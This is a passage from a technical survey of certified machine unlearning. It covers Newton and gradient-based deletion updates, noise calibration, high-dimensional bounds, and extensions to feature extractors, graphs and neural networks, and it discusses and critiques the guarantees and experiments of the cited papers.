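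2. takes a Newton step using the deleted points' gradients,
3. adds Gaussian noise to every weight.

None of these steps uses the retained data, so the owner doesn't have to keep it.

Let L be a limit on the length of one point's gradient, including its share of the penalty, and let M limit how fast one point's Hessian changes with the weights. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the updated weights are within

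2ML²m²/(λ³n²)

of the retrained ones, and they set the noise by the Gaussian mechanism. In the running example L = 2 and, with Guo and colleagues' constant, M = ¼. For one deletion the bound is 0.02 with ten thousand points, the same as the bound on how far the deletion moves the minimum in the first place. At that size, this certificate gives the owner no reason to run the update. With a million points, the bound is 0.000002, a hundred times smaller than the movement of the minimum.

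The bound grows as m², where m is the number of deletions in a batch, whereas an owner who leaves the weights unchanged needs noise proportional to m. With a million points, the two requirements are equal at a batch of 100 deletions, or 0.01% of the data.

The update can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) points, compared with n/d^(1/2) for differentially private training, because its noise grows with m² rather than m. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d weights has length about σ√d, and it raises the expected error on new data by at most L times that length. For the update, σ is proportional to m²/n², so keeping √d · m²/n² below a fixed limit allows m to grow like n/d^(1/4). For private training, σ is proportional to m/n, and the same calculation gives n/d^(1/2).

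The constants omitted from these rates are large. In the running example with a million points, the bound on the extra error from the noise reaches 0.01 after about four deletions with the update, but exceeds 0.01 at the first deletion without it. The true extra error is much smaller than the bound because each prediction depends on the noise in only one direction.

The guarantee still holds if training stops slightly early, provided the optimiser reaches a precision of order 1/n². Sekhari and colleagues cover one batch of deletion requests and leave a stream of requests as an open problem. Their stored Hessian is computed at the original weights, so it is out of date after the first update.

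### Gradient steps followed by noise

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses gradient descent instead of a Newton step. The owner starts from the current weights, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the retained-data loss, and adds Gaussian noise when publishing the result. If the curvature per data point lies between λ and β, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (β − λ)/(β + λ).

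In the running example β is 0.26, so each gradient step removes at least 7.4% of the remaining distance to the new minimum. With a million points, deleting one moves the minimum by at most 0.0002, and 69 steps bring the weights within 0.000001 of the new minimum, which is the same bound as for one Newton step. Each gradient step takes one pass over the data, but the owner doesn't have to form or invert a d × d matrix.

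The error stays bounded however many deletions there are. If the steps for one deletion multiply the distance between the weights and the minimum by q, and each deletion moves the minimum by at most s, that distance never exceeds sq/(1 − q) after an update. This bound requires the owner to keep the noiseless weights secret and start the next update from them. Starting from the published weights also works, but removing the noise takes extra steps.

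Neel and colleagues also state that the models from before and after a deletion are together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. This can't be true for every number of steps. Their formula reduces the noise towards zero as the number of steps grows, but the distance between the two minima stays the same, so an observer could eventually see the difference. Unlike a linear term, fresh noise does leave some randomness in the difference between the two models. With a million points and enough steps to match the Newton bound, that randomness has a standard deviation of about 0.000006 per weight, while the deletion can move the weights by up to 0.0002, so the noise hides little from someone who kept the old model.

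### One Newton step or two when there are many weights

Sekhari and colleagues' bound assumes that λ stays fixed as n grows. *High-dimensional* theory, where the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of points, usually fixes the total penalty λn instead, so λ shrinks like 1/n. The bound 2ML²m²/(λ³n²) then grows in proportion to n and is no longer useful. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* makes the same point with least squares, where the penalty's curvature per point has to vanish as n grows if each data vector has length about 1.

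A useful bound has to rely on typical data instead of the worst case. Suppose the features are random and each x has length about 1. Deleting a point moves the weights by a distance that doesn't shrink with n, but each retained x_i is nearly perpendicular to the Newton step v, so its prediction changes by only about 1/√n. The residual is u = Xᵀ(S̄ − S)Xv. The entries of S̄ − S are therefore about 1/√n, and X stretches vectors by only a bounded factor, so the residual has length about 1/√n. Dividing it by the fixed total penalty gives a distance in the weights of the same order. Another Newton step roughly squares the error, reducing it to about 1/n.

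The two papers share several authors and agree on all of this, but they differ on whether 1/√n is small enough. *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper discussed earlier, concludes that a single step is not enough, even for one deletion. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* proves that a single step is enough.

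| | Zou and colleagues | *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Gaussian | Tails no heavier than Gaussian |
| Guarantee | Probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, with δ = 0 | Models at least as hard to tell apart as two Gaussians ε standard deviations apart |
| Noise density | Proportional to exp(−a‖b‖) | Gaussian |
| Newton steps for one deletion | 2 | 1 |
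| Limit on the number of deletions | Below the order of n^(1/3) | Below the order of n^(1/4) |

Both papers require a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty of fixed total strength, and allow the guarantee to fail on a small fraction of random datasets. They measure accuracy by how much the loss on a new data point differs between the updated and retrained models.

The definition accounts for the disagreement. With δ = 0, the noise density can fall by a factor of at most e^ε over a distance r, where r is the error to hide. Gaussian noise exceeds this limit because its density ratio over that distance is unbounded. Noise that satisfies the limit has a typical length proportional to d instead of √d. As explained earlier, noise of that length can't hide an error of 1/√n without a lasting effect on predictions.

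The ordinary (ε, δ) definition also permits Gaussian noise, and for fixed ε and δ the required σ depends on r but not on d, so one step is enough under that definition too. The Gaussian definition describes the guarantee more exactly, but another step is unnecessary because rare outputs are allowed to reveal a lot.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their 1/√n bound is the best possible, but in their simulations, errors fell at that rate after one step and at 1/n after two. They also tested Guo and colleagues' method, after adding to the Hessian the penalty term that the pseudo-code omits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the losses of the updated models still scattered around those of the retrained models, but apparently less than with Zou and colleagues' own single step. They suggest that the smaller scatter is partly due to the different definition, and that noise in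 the loss may help because it affects some directions less than others.

Zou and colleagues' guarantee requires more steps for more deletions. For a million points, their asymptotic formula gives two steps for one deletion, three for ten and five for fifty, and no number of steps is enough for 99. The Gaussian paper's limit on deletions, n^(1/4), is about 32 for a million points, ignoring logarithmic factors. In its simulations with 5 to 50 deletions, the error grew roughly like m^1.4, where m is the number of deletions, more slowly than the m² in its theorem.

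The choice between one step and two matters less to an owner than the dispute suggests, because two steps usually still save most of the computation. Full retraining with Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps in Zou and colleagues' experiments. The second step also helps with Gaussian noise, because it reduces the error that the noise must hide, from about 1/√n to 1/n.

### Fitting the noise to the retained data

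Heinzler and colleagues reduce output noise by using the fact that a deletion certificate compares models only for one retained dataset R at a time. For a procedure with noiseless output f, they define its retain sensitivity as

RS(R) = the largest value of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m extra points.

The maximum covers every set that the owner might have deleted, while R stays fixed. For an update, f(R ∪ Z) stands for the result of training on R ∪ Z and then deleting Z. Their theorem says that Gaussian noise with

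σ(R) = (RS(R)/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

gives an (ε, δ) certificate for ε below 1.

A deletion certificate can require much less noise than differential privacy. For example, adding one number to 1,001 numbers evenly spaced from 0 to 100 moves their median by at most 0.05, but adding a single 100 to a dataset of 501 zeros and 500 hundreds moves the median from 0 to 50. Differential privacy requires enough noise for the worst dataset, so the evenly spaced numbers would receive about a thousand times more noise than a deletion certificate needs.

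Differential privacy can't use σ(R) directly, because neighbouring datasets would produce different noise levels, which could reveal which dataset the owner used. In a deletion certificate, both sides have the same R and can calculate the same σ. This requires the owner to keep the retained data or enough statistics to calculate the sensitivity. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do that efficiently and how little information would be enough.

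For regularised training, the relevant statistic is λ_R, the minimum curvature per point that the retained data and the penalty together guarantee. The bound on the error of a Newton step becomes

L²Mm²/(2n²λ_R³).

Two of the three factors of λ_R come from the squared distance between the trained and the retrained weights. The third comes from the inverse Hessian, which converts a gradient into a movement of the weights. For gradient descent, doubling the minimum curvature halves the starting distance and roughly halves the number of steps needed to shrink it by a given factor.

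The linear term already benefits from the inverse Hessian's factor, because minimizing the loss turns b into a shift in the weights. Knowing λ_R would therefore improve only the other two factors, which determine the size of the residual. For logistic regression, λ_R also has to hold over a whole region of weights, since the data add almost no curvature where the predictions are very confident.

Heinzler and colleagues deliberately don't fit the noise to the deleted points. Retraining on R is done without those points, so it couldn't reproduce a noise level that depended on them.

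### Fitting the noise to the request

Benarroch and colleagues do fit the noise to the deleted point, by changing the comparison again. In their per-instance definition, the owner calibrates the deletion procedure for one request and then runs it on both sides of the comparison. The retrained side therefore receives the noise level chosen for the deleted point, even though it never trains on that point.

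The noise level can therefore reveal something about the deleted point. An observer who knows R can calculate the retrained weights and measure how far the published ones are from them. With independent noise on 784 weights, that distance would reveal σ to within about 2.5%, and a large σ suggests an unusual point. The certificate doesn't cover this disclosure, and Benarroch and colleagues evaluate the privacy loss separately. Heinzler and colleagues' noise level depends only on R, so it avoids this disclosure.

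The method trains by T steps of gradient descent and deletes by K further steps on the retained data, with Gaussian noise added at each of the K steps. Let η be the step size, c the factor by which one step shrinks the distance between two weight vectors, and g_k the length of the deleted point's gradient at training step k. At that step the point pushes the weights by ηg_k, and later steps shrink the push. By the end, the runs with and without the point are at most

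N = η Σ c^(T+K−1−k) g_k

apart, where the sum covers the T training steps. If training itself has no noise, the theorem sets

σ = N / (μ√(2η(1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1))))).

The square root measures how much noise builds up over the K steps. μ is the largest shift, in standard deviations, allowed under the promised ε and δ. It is about 0.31 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The owner can keep one running total for each training point during training.

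Noisy training is harder to certify because the gradients become random. Benarroch and colleagues solve this for ridge regression, where the prediction error on each point has a known Gaussian distribution at every step. They bound each g_k with high probability and add the probability that the bounds fail to δ.

The experiment uses ridge regression to predict depth from photographs of rooms in the NYU-Depth dataset. A fixed neural network, DINOv2, turns 150 photographs into 38,400 patches, and the regression fits 1,537 weights to them with λ = 0.1. With 800 training steps and 80 deletion steps at ε = 1, the median patch needed one-eleventh of the noise in a uniform level that certified every patch, and 98.9% of patches needed at most half of it.

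The table gives the test error after a deletion at the much stricter ε = 0.1. The per-instance range covers most of the five patches that Benarroch and colleagues chose to represent easy and hard deletions.

| Method | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| Noise fitted to the request | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Same accounting, uniform noise | 4.5 |
| Earlier method with uniform noise at every step | 5.4 |
| Differentially private gradient descent | 3.7 to 3.9 |

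A model with errors of 3 metres or more is of little use inside a room, so at this ε only the easier deletions leave a good model.

### The linear term after unfinished training

Benarroch and colleagues also tested Guo and colleagues' method on this task, with σ = 0.5 for both the linear term and their own noise. For ridge regression, the only residual is the gradient left by unfinished training. After 1,000 training steps, the certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Guo and colleagues' method became competitive only from about 5,000 steps, while the per-instance method gave an ε between roughly 1 and 10 at every training length, using a single deletion step.

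This is a serious problem for an owner who stops training early and relies on a formula for the exact minimum, but it is easy to avoid in ridge regression. Benarroch and colleagues' certificate for noisy training requires diagonalising a 1,537 × 1,537 matrix, and the owner could use that matrix to solve the regression exactly. Deletion would then also be exact and need no noise. The test is more relevant to models that can't be solved exactly this way, such as logistic regression on a large dataset, where reaching a small enough gradient takes more computation.

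Neither way of fitting the noise works for the linear term, because the owner draws b before knowing who will ask for deletion, and redrawing b after a request would mean training again. The owner could base σ on the curvature of the full training set. But retraining on the retained data would then use that data's curvature and draw b at a slightly different scale, and the certificate would have to cover that difference too.

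## Use with feature extractors, graphs and deep networks

The certificate so far covers only linear models with a strongly convex loss. The owner of a deep network can put a certified linear layer on top of fixed features, or use a different method that adds noise during further training.

### Which steps fail in a deep network

A deep network's loss usually has many local minima. The gradient of L_b is zero at each of them, so the weights there still determine b, but the same b can lead to several different sets of weights. The minimum that training finds depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and the data itself, including any data point later deleted.

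This invalidates the masking argument. The updated weights may still be a minimum of the retained-data loss for the noise vector b − u, but retraining may end in a different minimum, no matter how small u is.

For example, suppose the retained data and the penalty give a model with one weight, w, the loss 25(w² − 1)² + 0.5w, which has minima near 1 and −1. The point to delete adds the loss −w, and gradient descent starts at w = 0. When b = 0, the slope at the start is −0.5 with the point and 0.5 without it, so training ends at 1.0025 with the point and at −1.0025 without it. A Newton step to delete the point moves the weight from 1.0025 to 0.9975 and leaves a gradient residual of 0.007. This deletion would pass the test, because the removal budget is 0.023 for σ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. But retraining without the point gives a positive weight only if b is below −0.5, which is five standard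 deviations from zero, so the sign of the weight reveals that the deleted point was in the training data.

The residual bound also fails for deep networks. It divides by the minimum curvature λ(n − 1), which the penalty guarantees only if the data loss is convex. A deep network's loss generally isn't, so a Newton step may be undefined or lead towards a saddle point. The bound also needs limits on the gradient of each point's loss and on how fast its Hessian changes, and no useful limits hold at all weights of a deep network.

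Guo and colleagues' method doesn't cover non-convex losses. They suggest that a local analysis of the loss might show that a deletion can't move the model out of its minimum. Later methods cover some non-convex losses, but according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, most of these methods need a smoothness constant that model owners can work out only for simple models.

### A certified linear layer on fixed features

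Many image and text classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which is a large network that turns each input into a vector, and a linear layer that classifies the vector. If the extractor stays fixed, the linear layer is an ordinary linear model trained on the extracted vectors. The owner only has to scale each vector to a length of at most 1. The owner should scale each vector separately, because dividing them all by the largest length in the dataset would let one person's data affect everyone's vectors.

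If the extractor was trained on public data, the certificate applies unchanged and covers the whole model. The LSUN and SST classifiers described earlier use such extractors. However, the certificate protects only people whose data trained the linear layer. The LSUN extractor was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not protect the people who appear in them.

If the extractor is trained on private data, the training has to be differentially private. Guo and colleagues prove that if this training is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and deletion from the linear layer is (ε₂, δ₂)-certified for every fixed extractor, the whole procedure gives (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal.

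To see why the budgets add, let E be any set of possible models. For an extractor φ, let p(φ) be the probability that the model is in E after updating the linear layer, and q(φ) the probability that it is in E after retraining that layer on the retained data.

1. The linear layer's certificate gives p(φ) ≤ min(1, e^(ε₂) q(φ)) + δ₂ for every φ.
2. The minimum always lies between 0 and 1. By differential privacy, its average over extractors trained on all the data is at most e^(ε₁) times its average over extractors trained on the retained data, plus δ₁.

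Together these give the first inequality of certified removal, and the same steps with p and q exchanged give the second.

### The house-number experiment

Guo and colleagues tested this combination on SVHN with a small network that had two convolutional layers. As a baseline, they trained the whole network with differential privacy, so that the owner could ignore up to ten deletion requests. For their own method, they trained the same kind of network, also with differential privacy, and took the features from its second-to-last layer. They then trained ten linear classifiers on those features with a random linear term in the loss. The Newton updates for ten deletions added about a tenth to the extractor's ε.

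At a total ε of about 0.1, the combined method classified 71.2% of test images correctly, compared with 22.7% for the fully private network. However, the extractor's budget covers only ten deletions. If the owner then retrains everything, which takes 1.5 hours, the retraining time averages about nine minutes per deletion, compared with 0.27 seconds for a single update.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to the linear layer, which can partly correct for noisy features. The extractor's ε can be only about 0.01 per person if ten deletions are to have a total ε of 0.1, and an extractor trained under such a strict limit can't learn much. Most of the accuracy probably came from the linear layer, using features little better than those of an untrained network. An extractor with random weights would have been a useful comparison, because it uses no private data and so adds nothing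 to ε.

The treatment of δ is also loose. The baseline had δ = 0.0001 for one person, which grows to about 0.001 over ten deletions. The baseline therefore used slightly less noise than it should have, which can't explain its low accuracy.

### A linear term without a removal guarantee

Adding a linear term to a network's last layer doesn't by itself certify unlearning. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds one as part of a method for data whose distribution shifts after deletions. The method also transforms the features and reweights the training points to reduce correlations between features.

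The paper's appendix proves that the linear term shifts the gradient by a constant and leaves the Hessian unchanged, so the Newton update keeps the same formula. This holds for any linear term, even one with almost no noise. The paper defines certified removal but doesn't prove that the method achieves it. It gives no bound on the gradient residual and no rule for choosing the noise from ε, and the loss has no penalty to guarantee a minimum curvature. The extractor is also trained on all the data without differential privacy, so even a perfect update of the last layer would leave traces of the deleted points in the extractor.

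Yang and colleagues also tested their method against attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data. The attacks were right 50% to 61% of the time. If half the tested records were in the training data, a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would allow an attack to be right up to 73% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with ε = 1, but also with much weaker protection against a better attack.

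### Deleting features and labels

Sometimes the data to delete is only part of each record. A leaked home address may appear in hundreds of otherwise harmless posts, and deleting them all would make the model less accurate. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023) replace the affected points with corrected versions and update the model to match. They train with the same linear term bᵀw.

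Their more accurate update is the same Newton step as before, H⁻¹Δ, but Δ is now the sum of the affected points' original gradients minus the sum of their corrected gradients. The penalty doesn't appear in Δ because the number of points stays the same. Another update takes less compute because it replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant, so it needs no Hessian.

Suppose the correction changes m points by at most M each, and changing a point by a small amount changes its gradient by at most γ_z times that amount. Then ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ_z M m, and the steps of the earlier residual bound give

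‖u‖ ≤ γ γ_z² M² m² / (λ²n).

Warnecke and colleagues give a smaller bound, with n² in place of n once their λ is converted to λn. Their bound seems to omit a factor of n that comes from summing the changes in n Hessians. Their derivation also uses the Hessian of the original data, whereas the bound here requires the Hessian of the corrected data. This difference doesn't matter for label corrections in logistic regression, because flipping a label changes the point's gradient by exactly its data vector x and leaves its Hessian unchanged.

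Correcting a feature can need much less noise than deleting whole records. In a training set of a million points with λ = 0.01, a sensitive feature might have the value 0.1 in 100 points. If the weight vector has length 4, γ_z is at most 2 and the residual bound for correcting the feature is 1. Deleting the 100 records in one batch, with the total penalty kept fixed, gives a residual bound of 25.

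To remove a feature from the model entirely, the owner sets it to zero in every record, runs the update and then drops its weight. For a linear model this is equivalent to training without the feature.

Warnecke and colleagues tested logistic regression on spam, Android malware, census incomes and diabetes records. They set the noise scale with Guo and colleagues' formula, using ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for up to 60 changed features with the Newton step, but fell quickly at 20 or fewer changed features with the update that needs less computation. On the spam and malware data, which have thousands of features, accuracy declined strongly as more features were removed.

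These results don't provide a worst-case certificate, because the researchers estimated the residual bound from 100 random combinations of features instead of taking it from the theorem. Their δ of 0.01 is also very loose. The Newton step saved little time in absolute terms. Removing 100 features from the malware classifier took 0.63 seconds with the Newton step and 6.82 seconds with retraining.

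They also tried their updates on a language model with 3.3 million parameters, trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with a telephone number inserted many times. Both updates made the number practically impossible to extract, while an epoch of ordinary training on the corrected text often left it exposed. But no certificate applies to this model, so the owner has to run a test like this for each leak.

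### Deleting people and connections from a graph

In *Certified Graph Unlearning*, Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022) extend the method of Guo and colleagues to graph data such as social networks, where a person's connections can be as informative as their own data. They replace each node's feature vector with the average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, and do this K times. They then train a linear classifier on the averaged vectors, with a random linear term in the training loss.

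Deleting a node therefore changes other people's data. If someone has four friends, the first round averages five vectors. If one friend leaves, it averages four, so each remaining vector gets more weight. After two rounds, the change also reaches friends of friends. The vector Δ then contains the deleted node's gradient plus the change in every other affected node's gradient. This can make the Newton step much longer and so enlarge the residual.

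Chien and colleagues bound the residual for three kinds of request. The table gives these bounds for logistic regression with λ = 0.01, about a million training nodes, two rounds of averaging and a node with ten neighbours.

| What the owner deletes | Worst-case bound on the residual |
|---|---|
| A data point, with no graph | 0.01 |
| One connection | 108 |
| A node's features, keeping its connections | 207 |
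| The whole node | 2,992 |

With no averaging (K = 0), the formula for a whole node reduces to the bound of Guo and colleagues. Much of the increase is avoidable, because the proof uses a limit of 1/λ = 100 on the length of the weight vector. Using the limit of 11.8 derived at the start instead reduces the last bound to about 70, which is still 7,000 times the bound without a graph.

In practice, Chien and colleagues use the data-dependent bound and retrain when the budget runs out. An owner who never wants to retrain has to rely on the worst-case bound. For this case, Chien and colleagues propose not allowing the deletion of nodes with very many connections, which would deny deletion to the best-connected people in the network.

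Deleting 20% of the nodes at ε = 1 from Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, took a quarter of the time of repeated retraining and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. A model that ignored the citations was much less accurate.

The proof relies on the same masking theorem, so it has the same gap. The repair described earlier should still work when the Newton step is short enough, because the residual is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which are now the averaged ones. The repair still doesn't directly cover bounds that the owner computes from the trained weights.

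For very large graphs, the averaging takes most of the time. Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, used a citation network with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges. Recomputing the averages took over 6,000 seconds, while training the classifier took less than 80, so speeding up only the classifier update saved little time. Their method updates the averages only near the deleted edges and adds the approximation error to the residual bound. It deleted 5,000 random edges in 20 seconds, compared with 1.91 hours for retraining.

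These certificates cover only networks that average features without nonlinear functions between the averaging steps. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (2022) explains that mixing features has limited the theory to such models. Yi and Wei also tried a two-layer network on top of the averages, with a linear term for each weight matrix, but they state that it has no certified guarantee. On a graph of products, the two-layer network reached 74.2% accuracy after 5,000 edge deletions, compared with 56.2% for the certified linear model.

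### Noise during further training

To certify a whole network, recent methods drop the linear term and add noise after the deletion request. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* proposes the following procedure:

1. If the weight vector is longer than a limit C₀, shorten it to that length.
2. Take T gradient steps of size η on the retained data. In each one, shorten the gradient to at most C₁ and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
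3. Continue training on the retained data without noise.

The proof compares this run with one that starts from a model trained only on the retained data. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step can add at most 2ηC₁ to this distance because the gradients are bounded, while the noise hides part of it. Step 3 never uses the deleted data, so it can't weaken the guarantee. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or a Hessian.

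The noise variance for each weight and step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T),

which is smallest at T = C₀/(ηC₁). A version that also shrinks the weights at every step has a different formula. In both versions, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so large networks are difficult to certify this way.

The first experiments used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters and deleted a random 10% of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, the noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, but it recovered quickly. The model reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10.

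A more practical test used a three-layer network on top of a fixed public feature extractor. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training was still below 20% on CIFAR-100 after 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) explains why the savings are small. The certificate holds for any two starting points within the length limit, so it also covers a start from random weights. If the procedure fails to reach a certain accuracy with probability p from the trained model, it fails from random weights with probability at most e^ε p + 2δ. At ε = 1, a 1% failure rate from the trained model means a failure rate of at most about 2.7% from random weights.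 A procedure that quickly restored good accuracy would therefore also be a fast way to train from scratch.

When the same researchers applied the procedure to a larger network, a small vision transformer, the noise reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and accuracy didn't recover after 300 further training steps.

The paper makes two changes to the method. The first is to add noise to one block of weights at a time, which keeps the noise per weight the same but makes each disturbance smaller. The second is to replace the worst-case distance of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between models trained with and without the deleted data. Deleting one CIFAR-10 class took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining, and the resulting model had 83.37% test accuracy, compared with 86.14% for the retrained one.

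The guarantee now depends on the estimated distance, and Dolgova and Stich present the certificate as conditional on it. They estimate the distance from ten pairs of training runs that share their random choices. If all ten distances fell below the chosen value, a new pair could still exceed it with a probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, which is far too high to support a δ of 0.00001. If the estimate later proves too low, the owner can recalculate ε for the same run, but the model already released will have had weaker protection than originally certified.
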